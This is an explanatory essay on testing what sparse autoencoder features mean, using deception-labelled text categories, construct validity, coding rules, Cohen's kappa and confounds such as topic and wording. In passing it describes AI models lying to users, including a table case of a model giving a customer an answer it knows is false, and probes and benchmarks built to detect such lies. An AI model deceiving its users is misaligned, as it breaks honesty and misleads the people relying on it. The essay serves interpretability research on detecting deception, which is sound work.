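# Testing what a sparse autoencoder feature means with hand-built text categories

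## Testing a feature's meaning with groups of texts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that researchers train to rewrite the internal activity of a language model as a sum of simpler parts, called features. An SAE may have thousands or millions of features, none of them labeled. To find out what a feature means, researchers often assemble groups of texts, such as deceptive and honest statements, and compare how strongly the feature responds to each group. A difference between the groups may show that the feature represents deception, or only that it represents something else deceptive texts tend to have in common. Psychologists faced the same problem in mental testing and named it construct validity in the 1950s.

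### What the autoencoder computes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each of its layers it computes a long list of numbers for every token. That list is the model's activation at the token, and it marks a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. The SAE takes the activation x and passes it through two layers of its own. The first layer, the encoder, computes one value for each feature:

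fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a list of learned weights for feature i, and wᵢ · x multiplies each entry of the activation by its weight and adds up the results. The bias bᵢ is a learned constant. ReLU is a nonlinearity that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. If the weighted sum plus bias comes to −0.4, the feature is inactive at that token; if it comes to 2.1, the feature's activation there is 2.1. The second layer, the decoder, then rebuilds the model's activation from the active features:

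x̂ = c + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …

Each dᵢ is a direction in the model's activation space, and c is a constant. Training pushes x̂ close to x and penalises feature activity, so that most features are at zero on any given token. Some other designs replace ReLU with a different threshold function. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals.

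Sparse autoencoder training favours accurate and sparse reconstruction and makes no reference to concepts. A feature that helps with reconstruction may therefore match a human concept, part of one, or a mixture that has no ordinary name.

### How a feature gets its label

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) describes the standard procedure for labelling a feature. Researchers gather texts that activate the feature, ask a language model to describe what those texts share, and then check whether another model can use the description to predict the feature's activations on new text. For *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), the researchers showed Llama 3.1 70b forty activating examples per feature, four from each of ten bands of activation strength, and tested the descriptions on 50 activating and 50 non-activating examples.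 *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a stricter protocol. It uses separate articles for writing and testing descriptions, and it adds harder negatives, which are passages where the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar decoder direction fires. The benchmark SAEBench reduces such a check to one number, which *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines as the share of held-out sequences for which the judging model correctly predicts whether the feature activates.

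A high score of this kind is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built baseline SAEs with either the feature directions or the activation patterns fixed at random values. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. So a language model can often find a workable description for a feature even when a large part of the autoencoder is random.

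### The category test and its circular form

A label summarises texts that the feature's own activations selected. In a category test a researcher selects the texts, usually in four steps:

1. Write or collect two sets of texts, say 200 deceptive statements and 200 honest ones.
2. Run the language model and the SAE on every text and reduce the feature's activations to one number per text, often the highest value at any token.
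3. Compare the two sets of numbers.
4. Name the feature after the category that scores higher.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) use the usual form of this test to find candidate "reasoning" features in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* They compare a corpus of reasoning text with a corpus of other text, rank every feature by Cohen's d (the difference between the two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation), and take the top 100 as candidates. Other researchers start from a single feature that already has a label and check whether the expected difference appears.

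Ma and colleagues do not accept the fourth step as it stands, because texts that reason step by step also contain more of certain words, such as "Wait", "But" and "Let". A feature that responds to those words would rank just as high as one that responds to reasoning. The same problem can easily arise in a test for deception. If a researcher writes the deceptive statements as sales pitches and the honest ones as encyclopaedia entries, a feature that responds to sales language will rank high whether or not it has anything to do with deception.

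A test is less informative when its texts resemble the ones used to choose the label. Suppose a feature's strongest examples are all scenes from novels in which a husband lies to his wife, and a language model labels the feature "deception". A researcher writes fifty more such scenes, and the feature fires on nearly all of them. We would expect this result if the feature stands for deception, but also if it stands for marital quarrels, guilt or dialogue in fiction. More scenes like these cannot favour "deception" over any other label that also fits them.

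*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes a real case in which the apparent meaning changed with the dataset, though in a single neuron of BERT, an earlier language model, rather than an SAE feature. The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences for the same neuron described dated historical events, and the top sentences from novels described a character taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. A retest on more Quora questions about songs would have confirmed the first reading every time. A clear pattern was also weak evidence of a neuron's meaning. Two annotators agreed on a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons, but also in 82% of the sets for randomly chosen directions, compared with 14% for sentences drawn at random.

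Retesting on similar texts can still show what a feature misses. Tian and colleagues had a language model write new texts resembling each feature's activating examples and counted how often the feature fired on them. Of 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human raters judged 79% of a sample of the texts that didn't activate the feature indistinguishable from its real examples, close to the 83% for real examples. This test can therefore show that a feature is unreliable, but passing it doesn't rule out any of the rival readings.

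### Construct validity

If a school science exam is full of long, difficult sentences, some pupils who know the science will do badly because they read poorly. The exam's marks may be very consistent, but a teacher who takes them as a measure of scientific knowledge is partly wrong. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, uses reading demands in a test of subject knowledge as an example of construct-irrelevant variance, which is variation in scores that comes from something other than the concept (the "construct") being tested. The opposite fault is construct underrepresentation, where a test covers too little of the concept. A set of deceptive texts can have both faults, for instance if every text is about money and none deceives by leaving something out. Messick treats validity as a property of the meaning that people give to scores, not of the test itself. The same activation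 values could therefore support "this feature responds to sales language" but not "this feature responds to deception".

Cronbach and Meehl gave the first full account of the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The correlation alone supports using the test to predict sweating, but showing that the test measures proneness to anxiety takes more evidence, because it might measure academic ambition instead. Researchers could then check, for example, whether high scorers also seem tense to the people they live with, and whether the scores are unrelated to career aims. Cronbach and Meehl call the set of relations expected around a construct its nomological network.

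Cronbach and Meehl also discuss a test similar to a category test. Thurstone and Chave had checked a scale of attitudes toward the church by comparing the scores of church members with those of people who did not attend. If the two groups had scored alike, that would have cast serious doubt on the scale. But the difference could be only one piece of support for it, because people also attend church for reasons other than their attitude toward it. Cronbach and Meehl add that too close a match between score and group would also count against the scale, because the two groups should overlap in their attitudes.

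Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, divided the evidence for a test's validity into two kinds. Convergent evidence is agreement between independent ways of measuring the same construct. Discriminant evidence shows that a measure is not picking up a different construct, and a test can fail by correlating too highly with a test of something else. They cite a test of "social intelligence" from the 1930s. Its vocabulary part correlated at 0.47 with the vocabulary part of a test of mental alertness, but only at 0.23 and 0.31 with two other parts of the social intelligence test. The scores depended more on the kind of task than on the supposed trait. Campbell and Fiske therefore treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method. A text category is also such a combination. For example, 200 deceptive statements that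 one language model wrote from one prompt share that model's habits of phrasing as well as their deceptiveness.

AI researchers have taken up this vocabulary mostly for evaluating what models can do. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 53.4% of the articles presented evidence of construct validity. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that benchmark designers should work out a network like the one Cronbach and Meehl described before they write any test items. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) applies the idea to language models that grade other models' answers, using some edits that should change the verdict and others that should not. Klein's *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) is the closest to feature testing.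 It concerns probes, which are classifiers that researchers train on labelled examples to read a property from a model's activations. Klein did not test SAE features, but the problem he describes can arise for any score.

### Target, nuisance and confound

The target is the property a score is supposed to track. A nuisance is a different property that could also move the score, as reading skill does in the science exam. Klein gives a short argument for why a good separation between groups cannot rule a nuisance out. Put in terms of deception, let T be 1 for a deceptive text and 0 for an honest one, and let N be 1 if the text is about money and 0 if it is not. Now take two scores:

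s₁ = T  and  s₂ = T + 0.5N

Under s₂, a deceptive text scores 1 or 1.5, and an honest one scores 0 or 0.5. Every deceptive text therefore outranks every honest text on both scores, so both have a perfect AUROC of 1. AUROC is the chance that a random text with the property scores above a random text without it. But s₂ also rises by half a point when the subject is money, even if the honesty of the text is unchanged. AUROC doesn't measure this rise because it depends only on how the deceptive texts rank against the honest ones. A researcher can detect it by holding T fixed and varying N, which gives the discriminant evidence that Campbell and Fiske asked for.

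A nuisance becomes a confound when it is correlated with the target in the test texts. If nearly all the deceptive texts are about money and nearly all the honest ones are not, a feature that responds only to money will still separate the groups well. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme case, using toy data in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that activates on these sentences may stand for "doctor" or for "male", and testing it on more sentences from the same data can't show which. Telling the two apart requires a sentence about a female doctor or a man with another job.

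### Three claims that one test is made to carry

Researchers use the same difference in activation to support three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that the feature fires more on these deceptive texts than on these honest ones. The four steps show this directly, apart from sampling error.

A stronger claim is that the feature tracks deceptiveness in text generally, including topics, styles and kinds of deception that the researcher did not test. A difference between two groups of texts supports this claim only to the extent that the researcher has dealt with confounds and included a wide enough range of deceptive texts.

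The strongest claim is that the feature reflects a state of the model itself, such as an intention to deceive. Even a perfect detector of deceptive text would not establish this, because a model that summarises a novel about a swindler processes deceptive speech without deceiving anyone. Templeton and colleagues, who found features related to lying and deception in Claude 3 Sonnet, warned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. Klein draws a similar limit around his own results, which show which properties of a text move a score but leave open how the model uses that information.

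The third claim resembles the standard that, according to Freiesleben, the psychologist Denny Borsboom sets for any valid measurement. The attribute must exist, and differences in it must cause the differences in the score. Freiesleben doubts that research on model internals can yet meet this standard for complex attributes such as reasoning, since its clearest successes involve narrow things such as a particular landmark or addition. An intention to deceive seems at least as hard to measure.

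Comparing activations does not establish whether a feature affects what the model writes. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove that statistics on how features vary with behaviour do not in general determine the size or direction of the effect of changing a feature. An intervention can push the model's activation in a direction it never takes on ordinary texts, so those texts give no information about the result. In one illustration, they used the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the feature that ranked first by a statistical measure of importance barely changed the probability that the model would continue with "Turkish", while switching off the feature that ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

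An effect on the output would not show whether a feature represents an intention to deceive, because a feature for the topic of fraud could also change the next word. The useful cases are those in which either the model deceives or the text is about deception, but not both, such as a model that misleads a user in ordinary wording or one that honestly describes someone else's lie.

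## Deciding what counts as deception language

"Deception language" could describe at least five different collections of text, and a feature might activate on only one of them. The researcher therefore has to choose among them before collecting any texts.

| What the category contains | Example | Whose belief matters |
|---|---|---|
| Words of deceit | "fraud", "liar", "to mislead" | Nobody's |
| Text about deception | "The court found that the firm had misled its investors." | Nobody's |
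| A character's lie inside a story | Anna has forty pounds in her purse. "I haven't a penny," she tells Tom. | The character's |
| A false statement made to mislead the reader | "We loved our week here," in a review by someone who never stayed at the hotel | The author's |
| A model's own output that contradicts what it holds true | A model gives the right answer when asked plainly, then tells a customer the opposite | The model's |

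The five often occur together, as in a novel whose narrator calls a swindler a liar and then quotes his lies. But they can also occur separately. The fake review contains no words about deceit, and a liar has good reason to avoid such words. The sentence about the court is sincere. Anna misleads Tom but not the reader, who already knows about the forty pounds.

The model's own lie is the hardest of these to define, because it requires some measure of what the model believes. MASK, one of the benchmarks used in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), has one prompt that pressures the model to lie and another to establish what it believes.

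### What public feature labels claim

The labels that language models write for features tend not to specify whether the text is itself deceptive or only about deception. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, lists an SAE feature from the early language model GPT-2 Small with the label "phrases related to deception and dishonesty", written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Read literally, the label covers words for deceit and text about deception, and it does not imply that anyone is lying. On the same page, the tokens that the feature most strongly promotes as the model's next word include "falsely", "fictitious" and "omission", but also "billing", "accounting" and "identities". Those words would suit a news report about fraud better than a letter written by a fraudster.

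Neuronpedia labels a transcoder feature from Gemma 3 27B "deception, lying, dishonesty". A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts the output of part of the model instead of reconstructing its own input. The feature promotes "deception", "deceiving" and "lying", along with words for lies in Hindi, Bengali and Chinese. This is good evidence that the feature is linked to the vocabulary of deceit in several languages, but little evidence that it fires when somebody lies in ordinary words.

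Neuronpedia lists a third label, "phrases indicating falsehood or deception", for an SAE feature from Llama 3 8B. This label combines falsehood and deception, which can occur separately, since an honest mistake is false without being deceptive and a true statement can deceive. All three labels are drawn from activating texts, so they don't show whether the model itself is honest.

### Lying and deceiving

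Philosophers' definitions can save a researcher some work in drawing these lines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying, which has four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it.

A true statement can still be a lie. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, though he believes the man is somewhere else. The comrade happens to be in the cemetery, and the guards arrest him. The prisoner lied, but he did not deceive the interrogators about where his comrade was.

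On the traditional definition, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Deceiving is broader than lying in that a person can do it with a true statement, or without words, such as by wearing a wedding ring to seem married or packing a suitcase to seem about to travel. It is also narrower, because it requires success, while a lie that nobody believes is still a lie. A text seldom shows whether its readers believed it, so a text category can sensibly contain only attempts to deceive, whether or not they succeeded.

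Fallis (2009), in *What is Lying?*, drops the intention to deceive and puts a rule of conversation in its place. You lie to someone if and only if:

1. you state something to them;
2. you believe that you are speaking in a context where a norm of conversation forbids statements you believe to be false;
3. you believe that what you state is false.

The norm comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who described the unstated rules that make conversation work. Fallis illustrates the definition with the sentence "I am the Prince of Denmark". A man who says it seriously at a party to impress a woman is lying. If he says it as a line in a play, or with a wink, he is not lying, because he believes the norm is not in force. The words are the same each time, so a coder who sees only the sentence cannot label it.

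Fallis left the intention to deceive out of his definition of lying because of bald-faced lies, which the speaker does not expect anyone to believe. In an example from the philosopher Thomas Carson, a student tells a dean that he did not cheat. The student knows that the dean thinks he is guilty but punishes only students who confess. This is a lie under Fallis's definition but not under the traditional one. Some philosophers reply that the student does intend to deceive, and others reply that he is not really vouching for what he says.

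The 2009 definition wrongly counts some ironic speakers as liars. When Mark Antony says "Brutus is an honourable man" in Shakespeare's play, he meets the definition because he believes the statement is false and the norm is in force, even though he expects the crowd to notice. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Fallis revised the definition in 2012 to require that the speaker intend to communicate something false. Antony is not lying under the revised definition, because he intends to communicate that Brutus is not honourable, which he believes to be true.

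### Hard cases

The definitions agree on most of the cases that a coder is likely to meet.

| Case | Is it a lie? | Is it an attempt to deceive? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | No | No |
| Sarcasm | No, on the traditional and the revised definition | No |
| A novelist's false sentences | No | No |
| An actor's lines | No | No |
| Translating someone else's lie | Yes for the speaker, no for the interpreter | Yes for the speaker |
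| Misleading with true statements | No | Yes |
| Leaving something out on purpose | No | Disputed |
| A bald-faced lie | No on the traditional definition, yes for Fallis | Disputed |

Under the traditional definition, whether fiction or acting counts as lying depends on intention. If an actor delivers a line about dying to make the audience believe that he himself is ill, the line is a lie. Such cases are rare enough that a codebook needs to mention them only once.

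Under the same conditions, an interpreter who translates a lie isn't lying herself. Suppose a witness says in Polish that he was at home all night, and a court interpreter who knows this is false repeats it in English. She wants the court to know what the witness said, and she doesn't ask anyone to believe it on her word. Her job is to translate him accurately. The witness, however, is lying to the court through her. A language model that translates a fraudulent email is in a similar position to the interpreter.

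Misleading people with true statements matters more in practice. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with him the night before. A feature that responds only to false statements would not activate on her reply, even though she is trying to deceive John.

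Philosophers disagree about whether omission counts as deception. Some hold that hiding a page of a newspaper from someone, so that she never learns about an earthquake, deceives her. Others answer that she is merely ignorant, since she has acquired no false belief. Omission is also hard to use in a feature test, because the omitted information has no tokens for the feature to respond to. A text can represent an omission only if an earlier passage states the fact that the speaker then leaves out.

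### Writing the category definition

Suppose the researcher settles on false statements made to mislead the reader. The codebook, which is the set of written rules that coders follow, might read:

- Include a statement if its author believed it to be false and wanted the reader to believe it. It counts even if it later turns out to be true.
- Exclude honest errors, sarcasm, jokes, fiction and lines in a play.
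- Exclude quotations, translations and reports of other people's lies.
- Give misleading true statements and omissions codes of their own.
- Label each sentence. Count a document as deceptive if at least one sentence qualifies, and record which one.
- Take the author's belief from a record made before the text was written. Where there is no record, code the text "unclear".

The unit of text to label depends on which meaning of deception the researcher has chosen. Single tokens are suitable for words about deceit, but a lie takes more than one token. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) gives an example in which a writer describes the Colosseum in Rome accurately, then claims that their family owns a secret passage into it. The text as a whole is deceptive, although its first sentence is true. If a researcher labels only the whole document,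 a feature that responds strongly to the harmless description of the Colosseum will seem to have detected the lie.

The rule about belief separates deception from factual error. In another of their examples, two people write the same argument that the Earth is flat. The one who believes it is being honest, while the one who believes the Earth is round is being deceptive. Coders using a codebook based on fact-checking would give both texts the same label.

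The five meanings differ in how hard they are to label. A coder can identify words of deceit, text about deception or Anna's lie to Tom from the text alone. To identify a lie to the reader, the coder needs information that the liar has left out. Because stories about liars are easier to label, researchers may be tempted to fill a "deception" category with them and then draw conclusions about lies to the reader.

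Pita (2026), in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*, proposes a useful way to write such rules, though his subject is language models that code texts for social scientists. He divides a concept into components that coders test one at a time, citing a passage of the text for each, and combines the answers by a stated rule. Some components are used to detect the concept and others to distinguish it from similar concepts. For a lie to the reader, the detecting questions could be whether the text makes a statement and whether its author disbelieved it. The distinguishing question could be whether the author wanted the reader to accept the statement, which separates lies from sarcasm and fiction. A text counts as a lie if all three answers are yes. When two coders disagree, their answers show which question they answered differently.

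### Two coders and Cohen's kappa

To check whether the rules are clear, two people who did not write the texts should label them independently. Neither should know the intended label or the feature's activations. A labeler who has seen the activations may call a text deceptive because the feature fired on it, which would make the test circular.

Suppose the two coders label 100 texts. Both say "deceptive" for 40 and both say "not deceptive" for 45. The first coder alone says "deceptive" for 10, and the second coder alone for 5. They agree on 85 texts, but some of that agreement would occur even if they guessed. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

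κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.85, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The first coder says "deceptive" for 50% of the texts and the second for 45%. If their answers were unrelated, they would both say "deceptive" for 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.225 of the texts and both say "not deceptive" for 0.50 × 0.55 = 0.275. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.50, so

κ = (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70

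The coders' agreement is 70% of the way from chance to perfect. Correcting for chance matters most when one label is rare. If the coders had agreed on "deceptive" for only 5 texts and on "not deceptive" for 80, with the same 15 disagreements, raw agreement would still be 85%, but chance agreement would rise to 78% and kappa would fall to about 0.32.

The researcher should also examine the texts on which the coders disagreed. If the 10 texts that only the first coder called deceptive all mislead with true statements, the coders probably interpreted one rule differently, and the researcher should rewrite that rule and have new texts labelled.

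Two coders can reach a high kappa by applying the rules in the same way, even if the rules don't pick out deception. They would reach a kappa of 1 if they both marked every text containing the word "lie", or if they both exactly followed a codebook that left out deception by omission. Coders could also easily share a mistaken idea of how liars write. Pita describes a similar problem in a study where ChatGPT and human raters judged romantic attraction from transcripts of speed dates. Their ratings correlated at 0.21 to 0.35 with each other, but only at about 0.12 with whether the couple exchanged contact details. Both treated negative words as a sign of rejection, although in these conversations such words weakly predicted attraction.

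### Whether lies leave marks in the text

*The Deception Archive as a repository of standardized datasets* (Borgese, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) lists three theories that lead psychologists to expect such marks. Inventing a story takes mental effort, which should affect its structure and detail. Real memories should contain more sights, sounds and circumstances than invented ones. Liars should also avoid details that someone could check.

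The evidence that deceptive language has reliable marks is weak. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, combined the results of 3,653 computer models that classified human statements as truthful or deceptive. The models averaged 74.4% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Earlier reviews had found about 70% accuracy when people coded statements by hand and 55.2% when computer programs relied on single verbal cues. Newer techniques had brought little improvement, and large language models did slightly worse than simple statistical models.

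Even 74.4% may overstate how well the methods work. Only about 12% of the research reports used statements whose truth anyone could verify. About a quarter used a collection of hotel reviews, with genuine ones from TripAdvisor and fake ones from paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. A classifier can score well on those reviews by recognising where they came from. Testing a model on a different dataset lowered its predicted accuracy by up to 4.7 percentage points on average, and in some earlier studies a classifier that worked on one kind of deception did no better than chance on another.

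Velutharambath and colleagues went further and questioned whether deceptive intent leaves any consistent trace in writing. They asked people to write persuasive arguments about everyday factual claims, such as whether camels store water in their humps. In the first German collection, participants argued for a claim and then reported whether they believed it. Arguing for a claim can change a person's mind, so participants in a second German collection and an English one first stated their belief, then wrote one argument for it and one against it. The three collections contain 1,031, 968 and 804 texts.

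None of the usual linguistic cues, such as pronouns, emotional words or sentence length, correlated significantly with deception in any of the three new collections. Four other English datasets had significant cues, but they were weak and sometimes pointed in opposite directions. For example, higher scores on a standard measure of "authentic" language correlated with truthfulness in opinion essays but with deception in stories about personal plans. Classifiers performed close to chance on the new collections, although a fine-tuned language model reached an F1 score of about 0.8 on one of the older datasets. The F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

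These results do not rule out that lying changes how people write. The texts were short, and the participants had little at stake. They also may not have been lying in Fallis's sense, because people may not think the norm against false statements applies when a researcher has told them to argue for a claim. People who lie on their own initiative, with something to lose, might write differently.

A lie written by a person may hold no trace of what the writer believed. If a feature still separates such lies from honest texts almost perfectly, it is more likely responding to a difference in how the researcher collected the texts than to deception. This limit does not apply to a model's own lies, because the researcher records activations from the system that produced the lie, and those activations may contain information that the model's words do not.

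### One broad category or several narrow ones

Most of this research concerns fabrication, where someone makes up an account. Borgese and colleagues collected 41 datasets with 387,995 statements, and fabrication is the main type of deception in 30 of the datasets. One dataset deals with lies embedded in a largely true story, another deals with exaggeration or minimisation, and the other nine mix several types. A researcher who borrows "deceptive" texts from this literature will therefore mostly be testing a feature on fabrication.

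An imbalance among types of deception can hide what a feature detects. Suppose 73% of the deceptive texts are fabrications, and a feature fires on 90% of these but on only 5% of all other texts. It will fire on about 67% of the deceptive category and 5% of the honest one. The researcher might report that the feature detects deception fairly well but misses some cases, when it detects fabrication and fires no more often on other deceptive texts than on honest ones.

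Natarajan and colleagues provide the most detailed recent evidence on whether a language model represents different types of deception similarly, though they studied trained probes, not SAE features. They took sixteen types from a 1991 taxonomy, including white lies, evasion, bluffing and hoaxes, and trained a probe for each on the activations of Gemma 2 9B. For each type, they gave the model simple factual statements with an instruction either to commit that type of deception or to be honest, and the probe learned to tell the two sets of activations apart. They then compared the probes' scores on responses from ten deception datasets.

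| Probes with similar scores | Correlation within the group |
|---|---|
| Evasion, exaggeration, false alarm, forgery, trick, white lie | 0.85 |
| Backstab, hoax, pretense | 0.59 |
| Bluff, concealment, impersonation, overt lie, partial truth, pressure dishonesty | 0.53 |
| Counterfeit | (alone) |

A correlation of 0.85 means the probes in that group rank responses in much the same order. At 0.53, one probe's score accounts for only about 28% of the variance in another's. So the probes measured more than one kind of deception, but fewer than sixteen.

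However, the groups are hard to interpret as kinds of deception. The forgery instruction was to fabricate details or evidence, and the counterfeit instruction was to make up fake sources or evidence. These are almost the same act, yet the forgery probe was grouped with the evasion probe, whose instruction ruled out outright lying, while the counterfeit probe was not grouped with any other. The wording of the instructions may explain part of the grouping. Seven control probes for behaviour such as joking and role-play also correlated with one another, at 0.47 to 0.84, so probes can correlate this strongly without having deception in common.

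Matching the probe to the type of deception helped somewhat. A general honesty probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689 across the ten datasets, and the best single replacement reached 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset gave 0.797, but Natarajan and colleagues made that choice after seeing the results, which favours the specialised probes. In a fairer test on new examples they generated for each type, the matching probe beat the general one for 12 of the 16 types but ranked among the top three for only 8. They concede that the probes may partly share a general signal of deceptive intent.

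A broad category can still be useful, because a feature labelled "deception" should respond to many kinds of deception, and a test on white lies alone cannot show whether it does. It also provides more texts for each comparison. This matters because, with sixteen small categories and thousands of features, some features will match a category by chance.

It is better to label the narrow types first and combine them afterwards by a stated rule, because splitting a broad label later means reading every text again. The Deception Archive keeps each dataset's original labels beside its own "truthful" and "deceptive" labels for this reason. Researchers built one of its collections to study how people tell remembered and invented stories, and labelled the texts "recalled" and "imagined". An invented story is a lie only if its author passes it off as true, so a researcher who wants only lies can use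 the original labels to leave the invented stories out.

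## How topic, wording and style can pass for meaning

Even with clear definitions and careful labels, the deceptive texts may differ from the honest ones in ways other than deception, and a feature could be responding to any of those differences.

### A perfect AUROC can hide a large error

Klein's argument about the scores s₁ = T and s₂ = T + αN holds for any α between 0 and 1. The earlier example, with T for deception and N for the subject of money, used 0.5, but α can be much closer to 1:

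| Text | T | N | s₁ | s₂ with α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lie about money | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.9 |
| A lie about gardening | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| An honest text about money | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| An honest text about gardening | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both scores still have an AUROC of 1, but changing an honest text's subject from gardening to money raises s₂ by 0.9, almost as much as changing the text into a lie does.

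If α is greater than 1, honest texts about money outrank lies about gardening. This lowers AUROC only if the test contains both kinds of text, and both are scarce when topic is a confound. If only 10% of the lies are about gardening and 10% of the honest texts are about money, a score that consists of N alone still has an AUROC of 0.90.

A nuisance can also affect a score even when it is uncorrelated with the target in the texts, if the model represents the two in similar directions. Klein simulated this for probes trained on uncorrelated data. As the two directions moved closer, the scores' response to the nuisance grew by more than 0.8 of the gap between the classes, while AUROC changed by at most 0.03 for standard probes.

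### Why sparsity may favour cues

Sparse autoencoders may be especially likely to pick up recurring words, because a word that is always the same costs less to represent than a behaviour that takes many forms. Ma and colleagues describe this with a simple model of the activation h on a piece of reasoning text:

h = a v₁ + b g

The direction v₁ represents a cue that recurs in such texts, like the word "wait", and a is its strength. The term g represents everything that varies between pieces of reasoning. It is random, with equal variance in each of k − 1 other directions, and b sets its overall size. All k directions are orthogonal. For deception, v₁ might represent the phrase "trust me", and g would represent the differences between lies.

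Ma and colleagues then suppose that the SAE already has the right k directions, as the columns of a matrix W. It only has to choose a list of feature values z that minimises

‖h − Wz‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₖ|)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, is λ times the total feature activity. The reconstruction would be exact without the penalty, which moves each value in the best solution toward zero by λ/2 and sets any value smaller than λ/2 to zero.

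The cue therefore keeps a value of a − λ/2, provided a is large enough. The varied part does worse because each of its coordinates is small. Their standard deviation is b/√(k − 1), so the more directions the variation covers, the more of its coordinates fall below the threshold. Ma and colleagues prove that the expected energy left in this part, meaning the sum of its squared values, is at most

b² × √(2/π) × e^(−u²/2) / u,  where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

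Before the penalty, the variation's expected energy is b². If a and b are both 1 and λ is 0.4, the penalty reduces the cue's value from 1 to 0.8. If the variation covers 100 directions, u is 2 and at most 5.4% of its energy remains. If it covers 400, u is 4 and less than 0.01% remains.

Some SAEs keep only the K largest values instead of using an L1 penalty. Ma and colleagues prove a similar but weaker bound for these. If K is 10 and the variation covers 10,000 directions, the SAE keeps at most about 2.2% of the variation's energy.

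These theorems describe an idealised calculation, not a trained SAE. A real SAE has to learn its directions, and if it has more features than the activation space has dimensions, they cannot all be at right angles to each other. It also computes its feature values with an encoder instead of solving the minimisation exactly. Ma and colleagues use the theory to motivate their experiments, and accept that information about reasoning might be spread over many features or mixed with cues in a single feature.

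The theorem also assumes that the behaviour has no stable direction of its own. If a language model represented deception in a single direction, that direction could take the place of v₁, and the penalty would leave it intact, as it does a word. So the theorem is a reason to expect cues only where the language model represents a concept in many varied ways. Whether it represents deception this way is an empirical question.

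*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that when two properties always occur together in the data used to train the SAE, no method that learns only by reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Deception and the vocabulary of crime often occur together in ordinary text, but not always, so an SAE trained on varied text has at least some chance of separating them.

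### Nine common confounds

Each row below pairs an invented lie with an honest text that also differs from it in another way. The last column gives a sign that the feature may be responding to that other difference.

| Confound | Lie | Honest text | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | "Honestly, I never saw the letter." | "The letter came on Tuesday." | The activation peaks on "Honestly" and disappears without it. |
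| Topic | "This fund has never lost a penny." | "Tomatoes need plenty of sun." | Honest descriptions of funds score high. |
| Register | "nah i was home all night lol" | "The witness remained at her residence." | Honest chat messages score high. |
| Sentiment | "The room was filthy," from someone who never stayed there | "The room was spotless." | Honest complaints score high and flattering lies score low. |
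| Length and position | "I posted it on Monday, and the driver said he had left it with a neighbour." | "I posted it on Monday." | The activation also rises towards the end of long honest texts. |
| Prompt template | "Lie to me. Lyon is in Spain." | "Be honest. Lyon is in France." | The feature is active on the instruction, before the answer begins. |
| Author | "I was delighted to discover such a charming hotel," by a language model | "nice place, bit noisy," by a guest | Honest texts by the same language model score high. |
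| Likelihood | "The Nile flows through Norway." | "The Nile flows through Egypt." | True but surprising statements score high. |
| Language and script | "Nisam bio tamo" (Serbian for "I wasn't there") | "I was at the office." | Honest Serbian scores high, and the lie scores low in English. |

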